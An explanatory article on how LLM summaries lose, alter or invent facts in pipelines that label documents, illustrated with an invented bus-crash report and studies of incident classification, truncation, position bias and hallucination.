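# Hallucination and missing context in LLM summaries used for content classification

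## How a summarise-then-classify pipeline works

A summarise-then-classify pipeline labels texts in two steps. First, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language, summarises a source text, such as an article, report or note. Then a model or a fixed rule reads the summary and assigns a label, such as a topic, a political slant or a score for how much harm an event caused. Researchers and public bodies use these pipelines to sort more documents than their staff could read, and many publish counts based on the labels. Because the second step uses only the summary, the label can be wrong if the summary omits or changes the fact that decides it, and the error may not be detectable from the summary alone.

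How much of a document a summary keeps varies widely with the instruction and the model. For topic modelling, *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) had an LLM reduce every article to ten words or fewer. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a study of document search, set no target length. Given the same instruction in that study, the model Llama cut documents to 28.1% of their original size on average, and Gemma cut them to 43.5%. Other pipelines produce a structured record instead of prose, with one field for each kind of fact.

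### An invented news report

The following report is invented. It is short enough to follow through every step.

> PORT ELLERY, Friday. A driverless shuttle bus mounted the kerb outside the central station on Tuesday morning and hit four people at a stop. Ambulances took all four to hospital with broken bones. The operator said the bus had misread a temporary road sign, and it has taken its other eleven buses off the road. A city councillor called the trial "a reckless experiment on the public". A passengers' group defended it, saying the buses had halved waiting times. Repairs to the stop will cost about $8,000. One of the four, a man of 71, died of his injuries on Thursday night.

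Suppose the label is the severity of physical harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts written criteria for such a scale in one of its surveys. Level 2 covers "moderate to severe injuries, no loss of life" and level 3 covers "small-scale casualties (1-99)". The Port Ellery crash belongs at level 3, but only the last sentence of the report shows this. Without that sentence, the report describes four people with broken bones, which is level 2. The last sentence is therefore the label-relevant evidence, the passage on which the correct label depends. It follows a quarrel about transport policy that is irrelevant to the score.

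### The AI Incident Tracker

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news coverage about harm involving AI systems. Its editors group reports of the same event into a single incident (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Labelling these incidents by hand was slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 of them had labels from the harm taxonomy of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, built a tool to label them with an LLM. The tool became the AI Incident Tracker, which is now part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

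*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a design that makes two calls per incident, where a call is one request to a model and its reply. Both calls used the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first call, the model received the raw reports, wrote a summary, and listed the reported harms under the categories of a harm taxonomy. It then assigned a risk domain, a subdomain, and causal labels that record whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was on purpose, and whether it was before or after the system's release. For Port Ellery, this call might return a two-line summary, entries under physical harm and property damage, and the domain for AI system failures.

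In the second call, the model received only the structured information about the harms and rated the severity of each listed harm across ten categories, from physical injury to loss of privacy. Mylius left out the reports' commentary because it had contributed to misclassifications, though he gives no figures for the effect. In the Port Ellery case, the model would not see the councillor's phrase "reckless experiment", so it could not raise the score.

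Only this second call, which rated severity, assigned labels from the record alone. The model still had the reports when it chose a domain, so a poor summary would not necessarily have affected that choice. If the record's entry for physical harm read "four people in hospital with fractures", a severity rating of 2 could be correct for that entry but wrong for the crash itself. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating for every incident. These help a person trace an error, but the justification for a severity score could be based only on the same record.

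Parts of the design have changed since. In its update note of 23 June 2025, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) reported unspecified changes to how the tool processes reports, a severity scale cut from 0–10 to 1–5, and a reclassification of all earlier incidents. The tool also began to list ambiguities and alternative interpretations for each incident. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the export of 10 June 2026, which held 1,498 incidents. By then the severity step produced more output. For each of ten kinds of harm, the export gave three severity ratings: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one that the tool inferred from the incident information. It also included notes on missing information.

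It is unclear whether the severity call still runs without the reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the model then in use and describes a plan to reclassify everything with a newer model and revised prompts, but it does not describe the division into calls. A current MIT AI Risk Initiative page describes "an LLM classifier pipeline applied to the raw reports", but that phrase would also fit the 2025 design, in which the first call read the raw reports. The two-call split is best treated as the design of April 2025, and as a clear example of a common arrangement.

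Other projects rely more on the source text. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a procedure for classifying AI incidents in the news. A small model uses a short summary of each event to discard those that look irrelevant, and a larger model classifies the rest from the same summaries. The models then classify each article from its own content "to enhance reliability", and the most common label among the articles overrides the summary-based label. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) skipped the summary step in *Whose Risks Count?*. Their main model labelled 9,001 incidents from each incident's record and the articles it cites, with a supporting quotation for every label.

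### Why builders summarise first

The obvious reason to summarise text before classifying it used to be length, since many language tools accept only a limited amount of text and news articles vary widely in size. *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025) tests a way round this limit, using a summariser trained on Slovene news to reduce each article to a short paragraph before the system compares it with others. The method relies on the expectation that a good summariser will keep the important names. Current LLMs accept far more text than any single news article contains, so the limit now matters mainly for small models and for incidents with a lot of coverage.

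The saving from summarising first comes from reusing the summary. If the summary is 28.1% of the article's length, the Llama figure above, labelling one article through it means processing about 1.56 times the article's length: 1 to read the article, 0.28 to write the summary and 0.28 to read it back. Labelling the article directly means reading it once. Five separate labelling passes would process five times the article's length using the full text, but about 2.7 times using the summary. Providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, so breaking even takes more passes than these counts suggest, and a builder who asks for all five labels in one call saves nothing by summarising. There is some evidence that the shorter text need not hurt later steps. *Text summarization via global structure awareness* (2026) reports lower computing costs, with answers as good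 as those from the full text and sometimes better, but the task was answering questions about a passage, not assigning labels.

Uniform input mattered more for the tracker. An incident may have anywhere from one sparse report to a dozen long ones, written by different outlets for different readers. Recording every incident with the same fields lets one severity rule apply to all of them. Mylius also wanted to apply new taxonomies to data that people had classified under older schemes, which is easier when all the records have the same format.

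The last reason for summarising first is that irrelevant words can distract the LLM. To reduce this risk, *Leveraging Weighted Syntactic and Semantic Context Assessment Summary (wSSAS) Towards Text Categorization* (2026) gives the LLM a summary of summaries, built up from clusters of text to stories to themes. *asLLR* (2025), which describes a system for ranking car-sales leads, suggests that the benefit depends on the length of the text. It measured perplexity, roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. Summaries of long sales conversations lowered perplexity and improved the ranking, but summaries of short ones could raise perplexity and make the ranking worse. A report as short as the one from Port Ellery may therefore gain little from being summarised.

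Removing commentary also carries a risk that reducing length and cost does not, because this design relies on the summarising model to identify commentary. A councillor's insult is easy to discard, but a doctor's remark that a victim "will not walk again" bears directly on severity, even though it too is a quotation from a bystander to the event.

### The vocabulary of errors

A hallucination is a statement in a summary that the source text contradicts or does not support. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe the usual division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, a summary that put the Port Ellery repairs at $80,000 would contradict the source and also raise property damage from level 1 to level 2. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source cannot confirm, such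 as a police investigation of the operator, even if the police really are investigating. Their own formal definition is stricter and requires a claim to be false, not merely unknown. The broader sense is more useful for labelling, because an unsupported claim can change a label whether or not it is true.

An omission is content in the source text that the summary leaves out, such as the death on Thursday night. *HAD* (2025), a project on detecting hallucinations, treats omission as a type of hallucination, whereas *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, counts inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately. Separate counts are better for studying labels, because a faithful summary can still lead to the wrong label. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source text supports everything stated in the summary.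 "A driverless bus hit four people, who went to hospital with broken bones" is entirely faithful to the Port Ellery report, but it produces the wrong severity score because it omits the death.

A model has limited context when it receives or uses only part of the text it needs. *PolicyStory* (2025), a system that condenses Indian policy news, sorts articles into topics from the title and first paragraph alone. A severity rater given only the first two sentences of the Port Ellery report would miss the death, which is mentioned later. Liu and colleagues call what a model can observe the "view function" and distinguish it from the reference against which its claims are judged true or false. In the tracker's 2025 design, the severity call's view was a list of harms, while the proper reference was the set of reports.

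To find out whether a label is wrong, researchers compare it with a reference label, which is the label that human reviewers agree on after reading the source text. For a small pilot in 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative produced reference labels by having two reviewers independently classify the raw reports of ten incidents and then settle their differences. In the invented case, the reference label for physical harm is 3.

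A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each true category receives each assigned label. Suppose a pipeline sorts 100 reports into fatal and non-fatal events:

| | Pipeline: fatal | Pipeline: non-fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: fatal | 2 | 8 |
| Reference: non-fatal | 8 | 82 |

The pipeline agrees with the reference on 84 of 100 reports but misses eight of the ten deaths. Kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance, as κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Both the pipeline and the reviewers call 10% of reports fatal, so chance would give agreement of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

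For ordered scales such as severity, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. If the reference rating is 4, a rating of 1 is penalised nine times as heavily as a rating of 3.

### Where errors enter

The first place a detail can go missing is the text the summariser receives. An article published on Wednesday can't mention a death on Thursday. If Friday's report mentions the death only in its last sentence, a system that truncates long inputs may cut it. The OECD's monitor bases its severity rating on the top three articles about an event, ranked by the standing of the outlet, so a detail found only in a fourth article doesn't affect the rating.

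The model then summarises the report. Even with the whole report, it may leave out the death, invent a second one, or write that a man "later succumbed to complications", a phrase that a reader understands but a crude rule that searches for the word "died" would miss.

The classification rule can fail even with a perfect summary. The criteria for level 3 use the word "casualties", which often includes the wounded. Here it evidently means deaths, because level 2 already covers severe injuries without loss of life. A model that counted the wounded as casualties would give Port Ellery a 3 for its four injuries alone. It would reach the reference label even if the summary omitted the death, so checking the final label would not reveal an error.

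The last step, aggregation, turns individual labels into published totals. One of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's preset charts sorts incidents by their highest severity rating in any category. For the Port Ellery incident, the highest rating is the 3 for physical harm. Without the final sentence, the incident drops out of every count of events at level 3 or above. Under this rule, one inflated rating in any category can raise an incident's overall score, but a rating that is too low changes the score only if no other category's rating is as high as the correct one would have been.

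## Errors from text the summariser never saw or barely used

The sentence that determines a report's label can be lost before the model starts summarising. Software may cut the report to fit a length limit, fetch only its headline, or split it into pieces.

### Truncation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and developers often set a lower limit to save memory or money. The simplest way to stay under a limit is to keep the start of the text and discard the rest, which is called truncation.

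Suppose the limit falls after 87 of the 102 words in the Port Ellery report. The text the model receives then ends like this:

> … A city councillor called the trial "a reckless experiment on the public". A passengers' group defended it, saying the buses had halved waiting times. Repairs to the stop will cost about $8,000.

News reports often end on a minor detail such as a repair bill, so a person checking the summary against this text would not notice that the text is missing a sentence. Even an accurate summary of what remains then leads to a physical-harm score of 2 instead of 3.

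Other labels survive the same cut, because each one depends on a different part of the report:

| Label | Deciding fact | Words needed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A driverless bus hit people at a stop | 24 |
| Cause | The bus misread a road sign | 44 |
| Property damage | Repairs will cost about $8,000 | 87 |
| Physical harm | One of the four died | 102 |

For topic labels, even severe truncation can be harmless. In *Beyond Token Limits*, Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Longformer, a small model built for long inputs, on laws, parliamentary speeches and news items that researchers had sorted by hand into 21 policy topics, such as health care and education. The versions cut the texts at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens respectively. The limit made no significant difference to the results on a test set of 40,000 documents, all at least 512 tokens long.

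The paper gives two reasons why reading the first 512 tokens worked as well as reading up to 2,048. About 83% of the texts had fewer than 2,048 tokens, and the first 512 were often enough to identify the topic. The first reason explains only why a limit above 2,048 would add little. Every test document had at least 512 tokens, so the second reason has to account for most of the result. Another comparison in the paper supports the second reason. On a sample of English documents, a larger model that read only the first 512 tokens had a weighted F1 score of 0.98, while Longformer scored 0.97 with up to 2,048. Weighted F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

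These models assigned topics directly, without writing a summary, and had learned from many labelled examples. The experiment therefore shows where the evidence for a policy topic usually is, but gives little information about how well an LLM summarises a truncated text. A bill's subject generally appears in its title and first clauses, whereas the outcome of an event, its severity, or the party to blame may appear much later in a text.

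The Port Ellery report is deliberately awkward, because news writers usually put the most important fact first and would open most reports of a fatal crash with the death. But a decisive fact can end up low in a story for ordinary reasons. A reporter may add an update at the bottom of an earlier version, or an article about a transport dispute may mention a death only as background. A severity scale may also cover a kind of harm that the reporter considered minor.

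How much text a limit removes depends on the document. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks*, Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz (2025) tested summarisers on datasets that included CNN/Daily Mail, whose articles average 656 words. A 512-token limit would remove about two-fifths of an article of that length, and a 1,024-token limit would remove nothing. In *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching*, Saxena, Tang and Keller (2025) note that keeping the first 16,000 tokens can be enough for news but not for books or film scripts. The books in their test averaged 139,219 tokens, so that limit would keep about 11% of an average book. It would also remove the findings from a long court judgment or accident inquiry that puts them at the end.

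### Headlines, links and excerpts

Sometimes the software can't retrieve the full article. The page may have moved, or a paywall may block everything after the first paragraph. The model then receives only a headline, a web address or a short excerpt, and lacks the evidence in the body of the article that is relevant to the label. A headline such as "Driverless bus trial halted after station crash" would be enough to identify the topic of the Port Ellery report, but not the number of people injured.

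In *Beyond the Link*, Martinez-Serra, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025) tested how well LLMs can classify news articles from their web addresses instead of their text. They used 1,140 visits to news sites by people in France, Germany, Spain, the UK and the US. Two coders independently marked each visit as political or non-political, and a third settled their disagreements. Six LLMs then labelled the same visits, once from the article text and once from the address alone. For the address-only labels, the models used the path, the part of the address after the site's name, which often contains words from the headline. They could answer "skip" if the path was empty or too vague.

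With the full text, Google's Gemma 3 agreed with the coders most often, closely followed by Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the test, agreed least and labelled too many articles political. Agreement rates were similar when the models had only the addresses. GPT-4o still separated political from non-political items well, but several other models became worse at it. The overall share of political labels hardly changed (chi-squared = 0.08, p = 0.77), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four.

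That test compares totals, which can match even when many individual labels differ. If a model labels 50 political articles as non-political and 50 non-political articles as political, the total stays the same. When Martinez-Serra and colleagues compared labels based on web addresses with labels based on full text, they found no strong or systematic agreement across the models, and concluded that "differences in inputs lead to divergent decision patterns". Web addresses may therefore be good enough to estimate how much political news a population reads, but less reliable for deciding which of the articles a particular person read were political.

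The errors also may not cancel out, since the November revision, *Beyond the Link* by De La Fuente-Cuesta, Martinez-Serra and colleagues (2025), reports that the models tend to label too much centrist news as political. The result also depends on whether publishers put the topic in their web addresses, as in "driverless-bus-crash", or only an identifier, as in "article-48213". The label in this study was about as broad as a topic label can be, and an address will rarely contain a narrower detail, such as the number of people hurt, unless the headline does.

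Without a filter for pages that aren't articles, a pipeline may also give the summariser a menu or a subscription notice. *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers* (2024) describes a system that collects pages from newspaper websites and selects those with the longest addresses, because short addresses typically lead to section pages such as "Sport". The paper also warns that a very short text may be a news flash or sponsored content, or may hold too little information to judge political slant.

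### Sparse original reports

The model may receive everything published so far and still lack the deciding fact. A score of 2 based on Wednesday's coverage of the Port Ellery crash would match that coverage but be out of date by Friday.

Comparing the score with human reviewers' labels does not reveal this error if the reviewers read the same early report, because they would also choose 2. Only later coverage can correct the score, so a system can fix the error only if it returns to the incident when new reports arrive.

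Sparse reports also make it hard to tell "nobody died" from "the report does not mention any deaths". A scale from 1 to 5 with no option for "unknown" tends to turn missing information into a low score. The AI Incident Tracker's entries record the difference in their notes on missing information, but a chart that counts only the scores omits it.

### Filling the gap from memory

An LLM given an empty page may write a summary anyway, whereas a person would usually point out that the page is empty. The model generates text from both its input and patterns it learned in training, and a reader can't tell from the finished sentence which of the two a detail came from. When the input contains little, more of the detail comes from the learned patterns. The instruction often adds to the problem, because "summarise this article" implies that there is an article, and a required field for injuries has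 to be filled in. The "skip" option in *Beyond the Link* gave the models another possible answer, and the section on pipeline designs discusses abstention further.

Saxena and colleagues tested how well Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o can summarise films and books without the source text. They had the models write summaries from the full script or book, and from only the title and the year of release or publication. They scored each summary with ROUGE-L, which is higher when the summary shares a longer sequence of words, in the same order, with a reference summary.

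| Works | Model | ROUGE-L from title and year | ROUGE-L from full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.35 | 13.68 |
| Films | GPT-4o | 41.85 | 38.94 |
| Books | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.71 | 11.81 |
| Books | GPT-4o | 36.31 | 27.92 |

Both models scored higher without the text. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the models probably rely on memorised content and do not process very long inputs well.

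Several features of the test make the gap look larger than it would be for news. The reference summaries for the films came from Wikipedia, which was very likely in the models' training data, so a model that reproduced the Wikipedia plot would score well. The full-text summaries often repeated themselves or copied passages from the source. The average book also exceeded the models' 128,000-token limit, so the models cannot have received the whole book in every case. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the advantage of title and year for films shrank to about one point. The experiment shows that a model can write a plausible, even high-scoring, summary of a text it never received, but it does not prove that a model ignores a short article when it has one.

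When an event is famous, what the model learned in training could hide a broken link. If the pipeline fetches an empty page, the model can identify the event from the headline and produce a mostly correct summary, though it may lack whatever was new in the article, such as a revised death toll. A model has no training data on the Port Ellery crash, which is invented, or on any event that happened after its training ended. It would probably fill the gap with what usually happens in similar crashes. A likely result is "Several people suffered minor injuries", which would produce a low severity score with no evidence behind it.

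A classifier can also rely on the model's memory by design. In *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), GPT-4 rated news outlets on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, using only their web domains and what it had learned in training. That is a reasonable way to rate outlets, but in a pipeline that rates individual articles, the same knowledge can influence the labels by accident. If an article's text fails to load but the outlet's name is visible, the slant label may describe the outlet's reputation instead of the article.

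Fact-checking gives some idea of how much supplied evidence can help. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which the best set-up scored 0.90 on macro F1 (an F1 score that counts every label equally) when researchers gave the model selected evidence, compared with 0.27 without it. The evidence consisted of summaries of professional fact-checks of political claims, so it was unusually close to the answer, and an ordinary news article would probably help less. The result shows that a summary can be excellent evidence for a label when it contains the facts the label depends on.

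### Splitting a text and merging the summaries

A builder can split a long text into chunks instead of discarding the end. Aly and colleagues describe a typical procedure in which the software divides the document at sentence boundaries and the model summarises each chunk separately. The model then writes a final summary from the combined summaries, without access to the original text.

Chunking is often better than truncation. Aly and colleagues report that it significantly improved summaries of scientific papers averaging 4,938 words. Some of their models could take in only about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so truncation would remove about two-fifths of an average paper. They used older models, such as Llama 2, and scored the summaries by their similarity to human-written ones. A paper usually repeats its main findings several times, so a good score does not mean that a summary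 would include a fact stated only once.

Chunking can separate a fact from the words that explain it. Suppose the software splits the Port Ellery report just before its last sentence. The second chunk is then:

> One of the four, a man of 71, died of his injuries on Thursday night.

Nothing in this chunk connects the man to a bus. Its summary might be "A 71-year-old man died of his injuries", while the summary of the first chunk describes four people in hospital. The merging step could connect the two correctly, but it could also count the man as a fifth victim, or drop him as irrelevant, which would bring the severity score back down to 2. The model calls covered the whole report, but no single call included the original text about both the crash and the death.

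A second round of summarising can also drop facts that the first round kept. If each round keeps a particular detail 80% of the time, and the two rounds are independent, the detail survives both 64% of the time.

Splitting does not have to cause this loss. Saxena and colleagues built a system that also processes a book in chunks, but it passes the model's internal representation of every chunk to the part that writes the summary, without first shrinking each chunk to a few sentences. Its summaries drew fairly evenly on all parts of the books, with slightly more from the end. The researchers trained it specifically for long documents, and they acknowledge that processing chunks separately can still weaken connections between distant passages.

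### Uneven use of a long input

Even when the whole text fits, a model may use some parts more than others. In one common pattern, called "lost in the middle", a model finds facts more reliably near the start or end of a long input than in the middle. This pattern does not always hold. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews studies in which some models favour the beginning and others the end, and the effect varies with the task and input length.

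Recent large models have much less trouble with the basic task of finding a fact. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and a question that only one of the documents could answer. They placed that document at five positions and compared accuracy. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. GPT-5.2's gap was no more than 2.7 points in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish. Another very large model, DeepSeek-V4, had a gap of 2.7 points in English but 6.2 in Arabic. Li and colleagues found that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

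Harder tasks can still produce very large gaps in accuracy between positions. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested the model MiMo-v2-Flash on a reasoning task placed inside about 64,000 tokens of other text. The model was right 96% of the time when the task came at the end and 8% of the time when it came in the middle. Repeating the task at the end restored accuracy in inputs of about 8,000 tokens but helped less at 64,000. The failures differed between models and grew worse with input length.

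64,000 tokens is about 73 news articles of average CNN/Daily Mail length, so failures like these mainly affect summaries of heavily covered incidents and of long documents such as public inquiry reports.

Summarising also differs from both of these tests because a question directs the model to a particular fact, whereas a request for a general summary leaves the model to choose what matters. In *ARC* (2025), a study of summaries of long legal cases, models covered arguments at the start and end of a case better than those in the middle, but the human-written summaries did not. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that every untrained base model it tested neglected evidence in the middle, although the evidence that belonged in the summaries was spread evenly in most datasets. In one legal dataset it was concentrated towards the end.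 Both studies included small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect may be weaker in the largest models of 2026.

Asking for a longer summary may not solve the problem. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) tested models that summarise several videos at once. In one dataset, the shortfall in coverage of the middle videos grew from 2.29 to 4.22 points when the requested length rose from two sentences per video to six. The models used much of the extra space on the first and last videos. Results may differ for text, but this finding is a reason to test longer summaries before relying on them.

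These findings suggest that the risk of losing a late fact depends on how the model receives the text. Truncation removes the end of a text first, but if a model receives the whole Port Ellery report, the death is in the last sentence, which is often a favourable position. If the software joins ten reports together and this one is fifth, the same sentence falls in the middle of the input and is more likely to be missed. Repetition may matter more than position. Almost every sentence about the crash helps to identify the report's topic, so a model can overlook several of them and still get the topic right, but only one sentence mentions the death.

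The order in which a pipeline lists its reports can affect the label. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reviews work showing that some models rely heavily on the earliest material, especially when they write very short summaries. In one of those studies, sorting tweets by dialect could make a summary favour whichever group came first. A study of framing, covered in the section on tone and political slant, also measured over-reliance on openings. A system that lists the most prominent outlets first may give their accounts unintended extra weight.

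Position can matter even earlier, when software searches for articles to include. Many search systems compare texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Research reviewed in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) found that changes at the start of a text affect its embedding more than the same changes later on, and that searches work less well when the relevant passage comes late. An article that mentions the Port Ellery death in its final paragraph might therefore never reach the summariser.

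Facts that come late in a source, such as the outcome, are even harder to summarise accurately if the summary follows the source's order, because they then come late in the summary too. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that the short summaries written by three of its models, though not by Mistral, became less faithful towards the end. The decline was similar for inputs of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, so shortening the input would not have prevented it.

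## Invented and altered facts in summaries

A model that receives a whole text can still write a summary that misstates it. In one early test, ChatGPT added entire stories that were not in the source. Later studies mostly found smaller changes, such as a speaker's opinion rewritten as fact.

### Kinds of error

For labelling, the division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations is too coarse, because a wrong death toll and a wrong speaker affect different labels.

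Three studies supply examples of six kinds of error. In *Hallucination In Summarization*, an early test by the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, ChatGPT summarised one television news broadcast six times. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated AI assistants' answers to news questions. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about the US legal fight over TikTok and asked them a reporter's questions. Only the GDELT test used ordinary summaries, but all three studies required a model to restate sources in new words.

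| Kind of error | What the model wrote | What the source supports | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items" | The tariffs were a punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking | EBU |
| Unsupported addition | A Chinese balloon over the US was part of the Beidou navigation system | The broadcast did not mention Beidou | GDELT Project |
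| Wrong entity or number | The balloon was a satellite, in orbit "since last November" | It was a balloon | GDELT Project |
| Wrong attribution | President Zelensky called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | Ukraine's economy minister said it | EBU |
| Merged events | Elon Musk resigned as a presidential adviser because of a dispute over an alleged Nazi salute (implied) | The dispute did not cause the resignation | EBU |
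| Overstated inference | A legal filing was "intended for legal practitioners" | The filing does not state its audience | Hagar and colleagues |

These kinds of error overlap. The merged events in the table also imply a false cause, and a wrong attribution usually contradicts the source. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) divides errors in summaries of financial texts into ten types, with separate codes for a reversed negation, a confused date, an invented cause and a missing qualifier.

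People often disagree about which type of error a summary contains. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was below 0.5 in existing datasets with detailed error types. Any breakdown by type is therefore approximate. For the same paper, an LLM sorted errors by type in about 100,000 summaries written by ten models, some of them older than today's LLMs. Information from outside the source and wrong entities were especially common.

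### How the errors arise

Most summarisers paraphrase instead of copying. The model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the source, the words already written and the patterns learned in training. It may replace the original wording with a shorter phrase that usually means the same thing but doesn't in the context of the source.

In one example from the EBU report, a BBC article quoted a union leader on "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity, an AI search tool, changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" and kept the quotation marks. The figure is right, but mitigation could include measures other than compensation. In another example, Gemini stated that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned their sale and supply, so the offence would be committed by the shop rather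 than the customer.

Paraphrase can also remove the attribution of a claim to its speaker. The Port Ellery report states that "the operator said the bus had misread a temporary road sign". A summariser could shorten this to "the bus misread a temporary road sign", which presents a company's explanation of its own accident as fact. A label for the cause would then appear better supported than it is.

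A second source of error is background knowledge. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) cites a survey that identified weak grounding in the source and over-reliance on what the model learned in training as two recurring causes of hallucination. A model can use what it learned in training to fill in for a missing text, but also to add details to a text it was given, especially when the story resembles a familiar one.

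People also add facts when they summarise. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) used summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles. An earlier manual review of the English summaries in that dataset found that 37% contained information a reader could not infer from the article. Some journalists had drawn on their own knowledge, and others had given a full name where the article gave only a surname. An LLM judged all the automatic summarisers that Gilhuly and Shahzad tested to be more consistent with the articles than the journalists were. A model that learned to imitate such human summaries would also learn to add facts.

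Facts that a model adds from its training data may be correct or out of date. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot made the same error in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Outdated training data is one possible explanation for such errors, but the EBU also found that assistants sometimes relied on old articles and sometimes misstated current ones.

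The third process is blending, which can happen when an input contains several stories, or several reports of one story, and the model attaches a detail to the wrong one. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted in the EBU report that assistants often combine articles published at different times. One of the EBU's test questions asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. Death tolls change as rescuers find more victims, so articles from different days can give different figures that were each correct when published. A pipeline that joins Wednesday's and Friday's reports on Port Ellery would create the same problem on a smaller scale.

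### Six summaries of one broadcast

The errors in the GDELT test probably came from a combination of background knowledge and blending. The broadcast, from early 2023, led with a suspected Chinese spy balloon over the United States and also covered a severe cold spell. GDELT gave ChatGPT the text in parts over three prompts and asked it to refine its summary as it received more. The second summary described the balloon story mostly correctly. The third contained errors in every run, though the errors varied.

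| Run | The balloon story in the final summary | Deaths from the cold in the final summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | China tested a hypersonic missile and shot down a US weather balloon | Not quoted by GDELT |
| 2 | The balloon belonged to the Beidou navigation system | None |
| 3 | The object was a satellite that could launch weapons | None |
| 4 | Not mentioned | One infant |
| 5 | Tensions rose after China tested a hypersonic missile | One infant |
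| 6 | China fired a missile at one of its own satellites, and a "space balloon" was over the US | "Some people" |

Five of the six runs contained invented material, and the other omitted the night's main story. The missile story in the first run used British spellings, although the broadcast was American, and GDELT noted that its details resembled British newspaper coverage from 2021. The sixth run also resembles a real event, China's destruction of one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007. ChatGPT probably drew on other stories about China, the United States and objects in the sky.

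GDELT reports hallucinations only at the third prompt, but one opening summary already contains a smaller error. It calls the American television presenter "Robin Roberts from New Zealand", whereas another opening summary says only that she bungee jumped there.

GDELT had summarised the same broadcast a month earlier without this problem. It suggested that OpenAI might have changed the model or that the earlier result had been luck. Six runs of an early ChatGPT on one broadcast cannot give an error rate for current systems, but they show why one accurate summary is weak evidence that a pipeline is reliable.

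The deaths matter more for a severity label than the balloon, which GDELT concentrated on. Two final summaries reported that a falling tree had killed an infant, a third mentioned deaths without giving a number, and two mentioned none. A classifier given only the final summary could therefore have labeled the same broadcast as reporting deaths in one run and not in another.

### The multi-document study of 2024

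Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested blending more systematically in *From Single to Multi*. They gave five LLMs two to ten documents and asked for a bullet-point summary of everything about one subtopic. The documents were artificial news articles and conversations generated from lists of facts, so the researchers knew which facts each summary should contain. An LLM judge compared each bullet point with those facts, and the hallucination rate was the average share of bullet points that matched none of them.

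By that measure, up to 45% of the content in news summaries and up to 75% in summaries of conversations was hallucinated. The measure also counted entirely true bullet points as hallucinations if they were off the subtopic or too general to be useful. The researchers also read more than 700 bullet points themselves and sorted the errors into four types. The table gives the results for summaries of two news articles.

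| Type of error | Meaning | Share of each model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pedantic | Correct, but adds nothing new, or is too general or too specific | 52–79% |
| Instruction inconsistency | Off the subtopic or repetitive | 23–87% |
| Context inconsistency | Exaggerates, oversimplifies or overgeneralises a detail | 11–36% |
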